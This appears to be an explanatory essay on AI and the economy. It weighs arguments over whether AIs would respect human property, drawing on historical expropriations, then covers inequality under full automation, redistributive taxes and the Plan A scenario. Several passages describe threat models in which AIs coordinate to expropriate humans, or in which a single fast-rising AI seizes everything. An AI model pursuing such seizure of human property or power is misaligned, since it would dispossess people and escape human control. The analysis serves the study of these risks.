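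If Assadi is right, expropriating the Cherokees hurt the United States, as his theory predicts, but the prospect of that harm did not save them. The fear of being next also spread mainly to other tribes. White landowners, whose own titles remained secure, had little reason to share it. Assadi blames the expropriation on Jackson's racism and the government's inability to police the settlers, and points out that people usually worry that AI will be coldly calculating, not hateful. But he considers Jefferson's plan economically rational, and the Cherokees would still have lost most of their land under it. A calculating AI might therefore take a great deal, even if it stopped short of taking everything.

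Filan also concluded from the case that property rights are hard to restore once someone has broken them. Even if seizing property were irrational for every AI, each might have a 0.5 percent chance of trying it. If there were 200 such AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would try is about 63 percent, and the rest would then have less reason to hold back. Assadi replied that the AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

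Tasmania is the closest example Assadi can find of a total expropriation that clearly benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost much of its technology. The Europeans who arrived around 1800 found no authorities to negotiate with. They killed many Tasmanians in a scattered colonial war and sent the few who remained to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. Some descendants of Tasmanian women and seal hunters are alive today.

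Assadi thinks Tasmania was different because there was an enormous gap in capability and no shared legal system. He accepts that the gap between AIs and people may eventually become that large, but he expects that by then the two will have lived under the same property law for a long time. The shared law would therefore have to provide all the protection.

### Three rules that AIs might prefer

AIs could settle on rules other than secure property for everyone. Assadi considers three of them, and his reasons for rejecting them show what his own argument requires.

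Assadi's argument depends on there being many AIs and a slow takeoff. A single AI that outgrew the rest of the world within days could own everything, and it would have no rivals and no trading partners to frighten. A human ruler with sole command of obedient AIs would be in much the same position.

How fast the takeoff will be depends partly on whether AI improves its own software faster and faster or runs out of ideas. Researchers measure this with a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Assadi thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that r has recently been above 1. But he puts the chance of a sudden acceleration at only 5 to 10 percent, because there would be no time during one to make many more chips or collect much new data. Anyone who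 thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than that should be less confident in the protection he describes.

A slow takeoff also gives AIs time to join the human legal system. Assadi expects AI abilities to stay uneven for some years, so that AIs far better than people at some tasks still need people for others. During that time they would work, buy and invest under human law, and they would have property to protect by the time they no longer needed people. This cannot happen at present because the law treats AI systems as the property of the companies that make them, so his argument is as much a proposal as a forecast.

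Another possible rule would reserve property for those with superhuman skill at coordination. AIs that could cooperate perfectly could take what humans own and reliably promise each other to stop there. Assadi doubts that they could cooperate so well, because even fully rational parties hide information from each other and cannot always bind their future selves. Reading each other's code would not solve these problems, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves. AIs could jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces an agreement, but one party might secretly build in a flaw. These are good reasons to expect some failures of coordination, but AIs could rob humans once without coordinating perfectly, as long as most of them believed the promise to stop there.

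Assadi adds that people with very unequal skills already respect each other's property. Amazon uses legal and technical systems that a man selling ice cream on a beach could probably never understand, and it doesn't take his ice cream. But a government more powerful than Amazon protects the seller, and he can vote for it. People who could not steer events would have to hope that AIs would protect them.

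The remaining rule is that AIs may own property and humans may not. Assadi sees no particular reason for AIs to unite against humans when they could form alliances that include humans. Most ways of dividing the world into groups never lead to war. He thinks denying AIs rights would make the division between AIs and humans more dangerous, as slavery did in Haiti, whose first emperor ordered the killing of the French there in 1804.

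Assadi puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. He thinks most of the risk that remains with those rights in place comes from a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that quickly overtakes everyone else. He still expects wars and revolutions in which some people lose their property, and he thinks AIs will eventually own most of the world's wealth whatever people do.

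### Whether secure property can exclude a group

A rule that only AIs may own property would require just a distinction that every AI could recognize, not a single dominant AI or perfect coordination. Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher with some sympathy for Hanson's view, explained this danger in *Might law save us from uncaring AI*.

Grace describes law as a promise by a very large group to side with whoever is under attack. To loot a minority, someone has to recruit a majority without being caught, and each potential recruit has good reason to inform on the plot. Looters must also worry that the precedent will be used against them. An obvious dividing line between the two groups weakens both safeguards. Everyone can guess which side the others will take, so less plotting is needed, and the victims look like a special case, so the looters have less reason to expect to be next. In the earlier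 example, the AIs would keep their 33 units.

Legal systems have, for long periods, protected some people's property while denying or restricting the property rights of others. The law of the American South prevented enslaved people from owning property while protecting slaveholders' land, debts and contracts well enough to support an enormous trade in cotton. White slaveholders did not expect to become slaves, because the law based enslavement on race. Coverture, a doctrine of English and American common law, gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. It lasted for centuries in countries where men's property was unusually secure, until legislatures dismantled it, mostly in the nineteenth century.

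To make the division between people and robots less sharp, Hanson proposes in Overcoming Bias that they live intermingled and settle disputes through the same institutions, so that many natural alliances include both. Grace similarly hopes for a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures. A commenter on Overcoming Bias observed that women and men are very different but so integrated that mass killing between them is unthinkable. Coverture, the legal doctrine that gave husbands control of much of their wives' property, counts against this remedy. Hardly any two groups have lived more closely together than husbands and wives, and that did far more to protect wives' lives than their property.

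Sometimes, though, an attack on a clearly marked group does frighten everyone else. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants could not collect debts from partners it had imprisoned, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants in general. The fear spread because the victims owed money to outsiders. Human rentiers could have similar ties to AIs that lent them money, rented their land or held shares in the same companies. These ties would give some protection, at least until the AIs found a way to settle their own claims on the rentiers' property before dividing up the rest.

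Foreign companies and immigrants without citizenship are a more encouraging example. Salib and Goldstein note that both have secure property in the United States even though they lack some or all political rights. So political power is not always necessary for secure property. Few governments tax such groups heavily enough to make their property worthless, because the governments would lose the benefits of dealing with them. But these groups have something to offer, and many have home governments that can retaliate.

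Animals are the most extreme case of exclusion, since people take their land and kill them without making human property any less secure. Assadi thinks people don't trade with ants mainly because ants can't understand an offer. If they could, people might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Filan answered that animals do seem to understand not wanting to die, and people kill pigs anyway. Assadi replied that animals themselves don't respect a rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how a stronger species might judge them. AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. This is a real difference, but Filan's impression is that most people who work on AI risk still eat meat, even though they have presumably considered how a stronger species might judge them.

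Whether AIs that took people's property would fear being next therefore depends on the rule they saw themselves as following. An AI that expected to become obsolete would have reason to object to a rule of taking from owners who no longer work. It would have no such reason to object to a rule of taking from humans, since it can't become one. Assadi's argument assumes that AIs would see the first rule in any attack on people. But in slavery, coverture and the Cherokee removal, membership of a group decided who lost, as it would under the second rule.

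Grace advises against writing such a line into the law in the first place, for example through separate laws for people and machines. This may be hard to combine with other ways of protecting people. A stipend or a block of shares reserved for humans would require a legal definition of who counts as human, and anyone who later wanted to exclude humans could use the same definition.

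## The view that owners prosper and everyone else is stuck

Property law protects what a person already has. Even if courts upheld every deed and share certificate for the next thousand years, this would preserve a rentier's $10 million but add nothing to the wealth of someone who owned only a suitcase of clothes. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that competition would make goods cheaper and better, but points out that people with neither wages nor capital would still starve unless someone gave them money.

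Many people already own very little. A Federal Reserve survey found that the poorest quarter of American households had a median net worth of $1,700 in 2025, down from $3,800 in 2022, according to Money Talks News' *Americans’ Wealth and Income Are Up, but Credit Card Debt Is Too*. The median for the richest tenth rose over the same three years from about $4.15 million to $4.94 million. Someone with $1,700 can still look for a better job or start a business with other people's money. Some writers expect full automation to permanently end both options.

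### Once money can buy talent

Rudolf Laine, whose essay helped inspire the AI version of the debate, thinks people without money can rise today because talent is surprisingly hard to buy. The rocket company Blue Origin started in 2000, two years before SpaceX, and its owner, Jeff Bezos, had $4.7 billion available. For most of its history it had much more funding than SpaceX, and it employs almost as many people, yet SpaceX is far ahead. A century earlier, the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane.

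Laine's explanation is that talent is rare, and that rich people often can't recognize it unless they are talented themselves. The most talented people also tend to care about things other than pay, such as a mission or an artistic vision. Investors therefore give large sums to founders with little money of their own, and the founders keep part of what they build.

AI would remove these obstacles. Once one AI system proved brilliant at research, anyone who could pay for the computing power could run a thousand copies of it. The buyer would not need to be good at spotting talent, and the copies would work on whatever the buyer chose. A venture capital fund could turn its money into hundreds of start-ups run by AI, without having to share the proceeds with human founders. Money would buy results more easily than ever, and at the same time people without money would lose their main way of getting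 it.

Laine expects careers in the hard sciences to close to humans early, and thinks intellectuals would struggle to stand out among so many AI-written ideas. Politics might stay open longest because voters probably want human politicians, but this wouldn't help if politicians no longer steered events. He does not predict hunger, and his best case is a society like Norway, but richer, more unequal and completely static, with AI in place of oil. People there would owe their importance to family connections, such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

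A high salary is a route into ownership for some Americans. In *The End Of Upward Mobility*, Milanović (2026) describes people in the top tenth for both pay and income from capital, who make up about 3 percent of the US population. In Mexico the figure is below 1 percent, because the rich mostly don't work for wages, and well-paid doctors and lawyers don't own enough property to count. The American group has grown since the early 1980s, while mobility between generations has fallen, so the route was narrow even before AI, and it would not exist without salaries.

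In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a reply to Laine on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that if AI gave everyone equally good investment advice, everyone would earn the same return. A family with a thousand times as much as its neighbours would stay exactly a thousand times richer, so inequality would neither grow nor shrink.

Alexander also imagines new gaps opening within classes. Suppose everyone receives a basic income of $50,000, and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half would start the second year with $25 million, while a friend who spent everything would have only the next $50,000. People who had collected interest for a thousand years would be vastly richer than anyone born later, though all of this depends on the basic income.

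### Why more capital has so far raised wages

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expect inequality to grow without limit. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, wealth keeps concentrating until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. They think this argument, though wrong about the past, will hold in the future.

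He was wrong, in their view, because capital and labour have been complements. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. They compare owners of capital to a few families who own all of a desert's oases. Each family can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so plentiful that their combined income falls and most of the benefit goes to the people who drink it. In the same way, when rich people build more machines, each machine earns less and each worker becomes more productive, so wages rise.

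Two formulas with invented numbers show how much depends on this. Let Y be output, K capital and L labour, with 100 units of each at the start:

Complements: Y = 8KL / (K + L)

Substitutes: Y = (√K + √L)²

Both economies start with an output of $400, split equally between owners and workers. The table shows what happens if capital grows a hundredfold while the number of workers stays the same, assuming workers and owners each receive the value of what they add.

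| | At the start | Complements, after capital grows | Substitutes, after capital grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $400 | $792 | $12,100 |
| Owners receive | $200 | $8 | $11,000 |
| Workers receive | $200 | $784 | $1,100 |

In the first economy, the owners have a hundred times as many machines but earn far less from them. In the second, the owners take 91 percent of output, and their share approaches 100 percent as they build more machines.

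Economists describe the difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms shift between capital and labour when their relative price changes. It is 0.5 in the first formula and 2 in the second. As capital accumulates, its share of income falls if the elasticity is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found strong support for the view that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. They also point out that inventors mostly try to save labour, which makes sense if labour is the scarce input.

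A robot that can swing a hammer removes the need for a person to do it. Robots could then build and run more robots, and they would stay useful as their numbers grew. The stronger the evidence that labour has been a bottleneck, the more change we should expect when robots remove it.

But workers in the table earn more in the second economy than in the first, and Trammell and Patel say that wages could even be very high under full automation. Their model explains why people who start without capital would fall ever further behind, but it doesn't show that they would be destitute. For that to happen, wages would have to collapse for some other reason, such as the competition for land and energy that Barnett describes.

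### Why the gap would keep widening

In an essay published on 29 December 2025, Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. They said about 25 percent of Americans had no wealth or owed more than they owned. If all wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned everything, the Gini coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75 as wages shrank to a negligible part of income.

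Inequality would probably go higher, because people with little wealth tend to hold the wrong kinds of assets. In 2023 the richest 1 percent of Americans owned 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by Americans, and the poorest half owned 1 percent, which implies a Gini coefficient of over 0.9. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans owned no shares. Ownership of private companies, which include many AI start-ups, is even more concentrated, and these companies grew from 8 percent of US corporate capital in 2000 to 19 percent when the essay appeared.

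If everyone then paid the same tax rate, saved the same fraction of income, earned the same return and avoided disasters, inequality would settle at a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But people save different fractions of their income and earn different returns.

Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 10 percent a year and saves half of it, so its wealth grows by 5 percent a year. Another family has $100 million, earns 12 percent and saves 90 percent of it, so its wealth grows by 10.8 percent. The richer family starts with 100 times as much and has about 1,500 times as much after 50 years. In the past, so much saving would have pushed returns down and wages up. Under full automation it would not have these effects, and the ratio would keep growing.

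The difference in returns is less certain than the difference in saving. Large investors can spread the cost of expert managers over more money, and they can buy into private companies that are closed to ordinary savers. But in an interview Patel published in June 2026, Trammell said that buying a share of the whole economy was already fairly easy. He put private companies at well under 20 percent of the value of American firms, excluding tiny ones, and guessed that access would improve in the long run. The difference in saving is enough by itself to concentrate wealth. If two families earn the same rate of return and one always saves a larger share of it, that family will eventually own almost all of their combined wealth.

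Large fortunes have not taken over the world economy, partly because heirs squander them and foundations spend them. Before index funds, even a careful heir had no easy way to keep up with the growth of the whole economy. Trammell and Patel expect fortunes to last longer if owners live longer, trusts stop heirs from spending the money, and AI managers follow fixed instructions. Large families could still break fortunes up. Alexander suggests that artificial wombs and robot nannies might let a billionaire have thousands of children, but other billionaires would have few, and their fortunes would stay whole.

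Trammell and Patel advise readers who want a large share of the future to get into private AI firms early and take big risks, although they warn that most who try this will probably go bust. That is poor advice for someone who only wants to be comfortable, because a person with just enough to live on has much more to lose from going bust than to gain from owning a galaxy.

### Houses, children and poor countries

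The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Trammell and Patel say a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited as a way to profit from automation. Nobody needs it to make chips, robots or energy, and very rich people will not compete for a modest house in Kansas City. It also comes with little land. The median American house costs about $411,000, which could buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of the house's value comes from an ageing building or from being close to other people, and Trammell and Patel expect both to become less important.

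Young people would also start at a disadvantage. American households headed by someone under 35 had a median net worth of $33,000 in 2025, down 23 percent in three years, while those headed by someone 75 or older had $504,000, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S.* Today the young can expect to catch up by saving from wages. Without wages, a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. If parents lived much longer and kept their money until they died, their children might spend most of their lives waiting for it.

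Poor countries would lose a similar way of catching up. For about 75 years, they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because their workers become much more productive once they get modern equipment and methods. If factories needed no workers, companies would have no reason to move them to where wages are low. Following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, Trammell and Patel conclude that each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person it started with.

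Natural resources could help a few countries, as oil has already helped Gulf states attract data centres. But income from natural resources is only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's. Even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well, their share of world income might not pass 5 percent for a long time.

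In the June interview, Trammell advised countries outside the AI supply chain to buy shares in the world economy now, through a national fund or by subsidizing their citizens' purchases. Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, saw more hope in freely available AI models. If they stay only months behind the best ones, companies everywhere could use them, much as Nigerians adopted mobile banking faster than Germans did. Using them could make a country's firms more productive, but under full automation the gains would still go to whoever owned the firms.

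### How much starting capital would be enough

A person who has fallen far behind the owners of galaxies can still be comfortable. How much capital that takes depends on the yearly cost of living (c), the yearly return on capital (r) and the rate at which living costs grow (g). If the person pays each year's bills at the end of the year, the money lasts forever when

starting capital ≥ c / (r − g)

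The capital has to cover living costs and grow as fast as they do. The table shows the minimum capital for someone whose living costs start at $20,000 a year.

| Return | Growth in living costs | Minimum starting capital |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $400,000 |
| 50% | 0% | $40,000 |
| 50% | 40% | $200,000 |
| 50% | 50% | No amount is enough |

At a 50 percent return, $40,000 earns $20,000 a year, which covers $20,000 in annual bills and leaves the capital intact. If living costs grow by 40 percent a year, a person needs $200,000 to keep up. That earns $100,000 in the first year, and $280,000 is left after the bills. The next year's bills are $28,000, so the capital and the bills have both grown by 40 percent. If living costs grow as fast as the return, even $1 million runs out after 75 years. A person who starts with no capital earns no return at any rate.

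Trammell told Patel that even without redistribution, "a little bit of savings will save a lot of people", because returns would be high or machine-made goods would be getting rapidly cheaper. By the formula, this holds as long as living costs grow much more slowly than savings. The r in the formula also has to be a return in money that pays for rent and groceries. Trammell gave the example of a robot that can turn into 100 robots within a year. If the price of a robot fell by 99 percent over that year, the owner could buy no more food than before.

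According to Money Talks News, the median American family had a net worth of $215,900 in 2025, just above the $200,000 in the table. But a family usually includes more than one person, and much of its wealth may be a house that earns no such return. At a 50 percent return, the poorest quarter's $1,700 would earn only $850 a year.

Those households would do much better if wages lasted for a while after returns rose. If a job paid all the bills and $1,700 grew untouched at 50 percent a year, it would pass $40,000 in eight years. If living costs also grew by 40 percent a year, the amount needed would keep rising, and reaching it would take about 70 years.

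### Whether land and energy would become unaffordable

Astral Codex Ten expects land on Earth to become much more valuable as the population grows and spreads into space, because machines can't easily make more of it. Trammell and Patel see few signs that natural resources' share of world income will soon rise much above 5 percent, though they expect it to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world.

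Even if landowners' share of income stayed the same, rents would rise as fast as the economy. If the world economy grew by 40 percent a year, rent from the same land would also grow by 40 percent a year. For rents to stay flat, landowners' share would have to shrink as fast as the economy grew. This could happen for some time if machines made it possible to produce more with less land. The supply of energy can expand more easily than the supply of land, because people or robots can build more solar panels and power stations. The price of energy need not rise until sites for them run short.

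Land is also only part of the cost of living. Suppose $2,000 of the $20,000 pays for land and grows by 40 percent a year, while everything else stays at $18,000. At a 50 percent return, the land requires $20,000 of starting capital and everything else requires $36,000, for a total of $56,000. If the price of everything else halved each year, the total would be $38,000. People who no longer had to live near a job could also move somewhere cheaper, at least until that land was needed for machines too.

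The $20,000 set aside for land in this example would also buy the land, because investors price land at its rent divided by r − g. So although the cheap house is a poor way to profit from automation, people who own the land under their homes have already paid for the part of their future costs most likely to rise sharply. They would still have to pay any tax on the land's rising value. The same formula suggests that investors can't expect rents to grow at the rate of return forever, since land would then have an infinite price. But rents could do so for decades, long enough to ruin someone with modest savings.

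### Replies from economists

Imas doubts the labour share has to collapse, because people who tire of machine-made goods might turn to the kind of human work Ben Thompson describes. In one of his experiments, people paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. When they learned there were 500 copies, they offered much less for the human-made print but the same amount for the AI print. Imas thinks buyers wanted a connection with the artist.

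Trammell answered by imagining a Mongolian economist centuries ago, who might have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Rich people who always want more machines also tend to save more than those who don't, so in the long run their tastes would have the most influence on spending. If that happens, total spending on human work could still grow, but it would be a shrinking share of the economy.

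Brian Albrecht, in Economic Forces, argues that the labour share can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps growing forever. Endless growth requires every additional machine to earn enough to cover its depreciation and reward savers for waiting. Albrecht compares capital to water in a leaky bucket, which loses more the fuller it gets. Rapid progress speeds up depreciation, because new chips make old ones obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value each year and savers want 3 percent, a machine has to earn 33 percent a year. If returns fall below that level, capital stops growing, and workers keep some share of income.

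The objection works well against the claim that the labour share must reach exactly zero, but is less convincing as a reason to expect that people without capital would be fine. Zvi asks why anyone would study how easily capital replaces labour in a world where capital has already replaced it. The 33 percent hurdle also depends on rapid progress. Albrecht suggests that physical wear alone might be 5 percent a year, so if progress stopped, the hurdle would fall to about 8 percent.

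Who benefits also depends on what stops capital from growing. If the limit is a shortage of human labor, workers receive their share of a much larger economy and live well, but then machines have not fully replaced them. If the limit is a shortage of land, landowners receive that share instead. Wealth would keep concentrating even after growth ended, because returns would settle at a level where only the most patient people kept their savings and everyone else gradually spent theirs.

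The economist Tom Holden objects that what people consume matters more than what they own. Someone who owns a trillion dollars' worth of robot factories but spends $100,000 a year lives no better than anyone else who spends $100,000. Holden would therefore tax consumption and leave investment alone. Zvi, who summarizes the argument, mostly agrees. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to ageing, even if other people owned galaxies.

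Trammell and Patel reply that taxing consumption could equalize what people have to spend, but only spreading ownership of capital would keep power from concentrating. Zvi also considers concentrated power the best reason to worry about inequality. An owner who spends very little can still use a trillion dollars to buy newspapers or influence elections. But if only machines steer events, that danger has either passed or already done its damage, and Holden's standard is the better test of whether people are comfortable. A person with no capital still fails it, because without wages or transfers they would have nothing to consume.

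## The view that abundance makes a small share enough

Scott Alexander argues, half in jest, in "Permanent Moon Ownership" on Astral Codex Ten that those transfers might cost the givers almost nothing. He expects AI to lead either to annihilation or to limitless plenty, with only a tiny range of futures in between where a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he thinks other people would be fine, because some oligarchs give to charity. Dario Amodei has pledged a tenth of his wealth, so the worst case Alexander describes for them is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

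The arithmetic behind the joke is correct. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so someone who gave away a tenth of such a galaxy could provide more than one star for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive and still keep at least 90 billion. In an earlier post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also suggested that well-aligned superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than any person, might even out inequality on their own, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two.

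Zvi accepts a version of the argument that relies on taxes instead of gifts, conceding that a very small tax would support everyone as long as people stayed in control. If they had lost control, the tax would be just as affordable, but whoever held power would have to choose to impose it.

### How small a tax would do

The tax needed to pay everyone the same income is easy to work out:

tax rate = payment per person / output per person

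Suppose a country produces $90,000 per person a year, roughly as much as the United States, and its government wants to pay every resident $30,000. The tax to fund this would take a third of everything the country produces. If output grows tenfold while the population and the payment stay the same, the tax falls to a thirtieth of output. The table also shows the tax needed for the whole world, which produces about $14,000 per person, and the tax needed if the payment grows as fast as output.

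| Growth in output | Rich country, $30,000 each | Whole world, $30,000 each | Rich country, payment grows with output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 214%, which is impossible | 33% |
| 10 times | 3.3% | 21% | 33% |
| 100 times | 0.33% | 2.1% | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 0.033% | 0.21% | 33% |

Giving everyone on Earth $30,000 a year would currently cost more than twice what the world produces. If the world economy grew a hundredfold, it would cost 2.1 percent of output. That is still three times the 0.7 percent of national income that the United Nations asks rich countries to give in aid, a target most of them miss.

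It also matters how much output has grown by the time wages collapse. Output takes 116 years to grow tenfold at 2 percent a year, but only about four years at 80 percent. If wages collapsed when output had only doubled, the rich country would need a tax of 17 percent, and the world as a whole could not yet afford the payment.

Rising rents would make the tax higher, but the argument would still hold. Suppose $3,000 of the $30,000 pays for land, and rents rise as fast as the economy. The tax could then never fall below 3.3 percent, because the cost of land would stay the same share of output. After hundredfold growth, the rich country would need a tax of 3.6 percent instead of 0.33 percent, which is still lower than many sales taxes.

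Abundance does much less for relative poverty. Suppose all income comes from capital, and people own capital as unequally as Americans own wealth today, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. If a government taxes that income at a flat rate and pays the money out equally, the coefficient falls by the same percentage as the tax rate, so a tax of 0.33 percent lowers it from 0.75 to 0.7475. However rich the country became, the government would need a tax of 44 percent to reach 0.42, the American figure for income before redistribution.

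Even absolute poverty could return in a new form. Rich countries have almost ended famine, but people there still die because they can't afford a home or medical treatment. Similarly, a payment that covers everything a comfortable person bought in 2026 might not cover a treatment for ageing invented later. This would hardly matter if machines could make the treatment cheaply, but if it required something scarce, people living on the payment would have to bid for it against people who own galaxies.

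### The world of Plan A

One of the most detailed pictures of life on a small share is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's AI data centres, pause in the mid-2030s at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and put off superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present an interview with Kokotajlo, report that the group gives something like Plan A a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of catastrophe.

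By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario still have jobs. Everyone receives a "Citizen's Dividend". Governments fund it by limiting how many robots and how much compute companies may build, and auctioning the permits. According to Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026), the American limit in 2032 is 80 million robots, and a permit for one costs about $200,000. Selling all 80 million permits at that price would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each of 340 million Americans. Even without the compute permits, that is close to the $45,000 dividend that Bayesian Investor gives for 2032.

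Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives different figures, with a dividend that starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The dividend rises with the production of compute, and the dollar amounts allow for rapidly falling prices. This 64-fold rise is hard to reconcile with the rest of the scenario, in which American output grows by a little over 80 percent a year, or slightly more than threefold in two years. Either the dividend takes a rapidly growing share of output, or the price adjustment accounts for most of the increase. The case for abundance doesn't depend on the larger figure, though, since most people could live comfortably on $45,000.

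When the dividend begins, people in Plan A have lost their jobs but can still vote, like the retired teacher. Alexander attributes their good decisions partly to trustworthy AI forecasters, which persuade voters that the alternatives are much worse. Around 2040, governments give AIs they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to make everyday policy. The scenario therefore shows how people might secure an income before they lose power, but not how they could obtain one afterwards.

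The plan for space appears in an Epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Alexander says the group left it out of the main text because auctions for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington. Everyone in this future has rights, including protection from slavery and torture. According to the supplement, it might take a superintelligence to work out exactly what counts as slavery or torture.

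Everyone also receives a claim on the resources of space, which they may sell, perhaps after a waiting period. An equal share would be huge. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* estimates that people could reach and settle about 4 billion galaxies, or half a galaxy for each person alive. But the shares don't stay equal, because people who were rich before AGI can trade what they own on Earth for other people's claims. The Epilogue accepts that this would create a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by 2026 standards.

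### What a larger share could buy

The Epilogue's bargain looks generous if extra galaxies provide only luxuries. A second mansion adds less to a person's life than the first, and a thousandth adds almost nothing. But extra years of life may not lose value in this way, and a thousand galaxies hold about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so they could keep a mind running about a thousand times as long. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* similarly notes that matter may eventually decay and black holes will evaporate, so a small share of the cosmos limits how long a person or a civilization can last.

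A star like the Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts for around 10 billion years. Someone who could store all that energy and lived on 10,000 watts could last 4 × 10^32 years, and a neighbour with a thousand such stars could last a thousand times longer. The first person would die far earlier because of how people happened to divide wealth in the decade when AGI arrived, which is a serious complaint about fairness. Although the complaint is about life and death, it concerns relative poverty, because nobody would call the first person destitute.

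A more practical worry is that people would sell their claims for too little. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted this would happen with claims to galaxies, arguing that if everyone received one, there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell.

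Russians who sold their vouchers also needed cash more badly than people in Plan A would. Inflation was wiping out the Russians' savings, whereas people in Plan A would have a dividend to live on. Even so, some people would surely swap their galaxy for a bigger house, since a galaxy millions of light-years away would pay nothing for millions of years. They would still be comfortable on the dividend, but their descendants might regret the sale.

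A government could forbid people to sell, lease or borrow against their share. American law similarly stops people from signing away their Social Security benefits. A ban would block some trades that both sides wanted. It might also leave resources idle if their owners had no plans for them, though owners could avoid this by having robots mine their share and send the output home. Someone would also have to enforce the ban across millions of light-years, and people who could not steer events would have no say in who that was.

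Another remedy is to distribute space in stages. One possibility raised in the supplement is to distribute 10 percent of resources now, 10 percent in a century and 10 percent in a millennium. A variant would allocate everything within 1,000 light-years now, then assign each further 1,000-light-year shell through some later contest or civic process. People would have less reason to grab wealth recklessly before AGI if the first division did not settle everything. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues similarly for delaying decisions about space and for making new forms of global government explicitly temporary.

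But later rounds would give people new ways to cheat. They could collect more shares by copying themselves or by raising huge numbers of loyal children. A rule that counted all of a person's copies as one claimant would still leave them free to raise the children. The winners of one round could also use their resources to make themselves smarter and win the next. Delay helps people only if they still have some power when the later rounds come. If their influence is shrinking, they would do better to insist on a large first round.

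### Taxes, funds and grants of shares

A government that wanted to share the gains on Earth would also have to choose what to tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare the main options in a model that represents output as

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

K is physical capital, including robots and computer chips. H is human thinking, and AI is software that can also think. G combines the two kinds of thinking, and F combines the result with physical capital. Thought and physical capital are complements in the model, because machines and instructions need each other to produce anything.

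The scenarios differ in how well software replaces people. If AI remains a tool, or if people still have to do some essential tasks, human thinking stays scarce. Labour then keeps a steady share of income, and inequality rises at first but eventually falls back towards its earlier level. Under full automation, labour's share falls to zero. The share going to AI software also falls towards zero, perhaps after a temporary surge, because software can spread to all the available hardware almost at once. Chips and robots become the bottleneck, and the share going to the owners of physical capital approaches 100 percent.

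In another scenario, AIs control their own earnings and build up capital alongside people. The human economy may remain fairly equal, but its share of the total economy shrinks to almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues also describe a scenario where AIs seize all capital, which would make any redistribution policy irrelevant.

The table shows how the policies work if people still own the capital after full automation. A basic income is a way of paying money out, so its effect on inequality depends on where the money comes from.

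| Policy | Who owns the capital | Effect on income inequality | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax that funds a basic income | The same few people | Falls as the tax rate rises | Owners can move or hide capital |
| Robot and compute permits that fund a basic income | The same few people | Similar to a capital tax | Needs close monitoring |
| Consumption tax that funds a basic income | The same few people | Falls by less | Misses resources that AIs use for their own purposes |
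| Land or energy tax that funds a basic income | The same few people | Probably falls by less | Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income today |
| Tax on the use of AI software | The same few people | Almost none in the long run | Software's share of income shrinks |
| Grants of shares, or a public fund that pays everyone equally | Everyone | Falls, along with inequality in ownership | Fails if people can sell or accumulate the shares |

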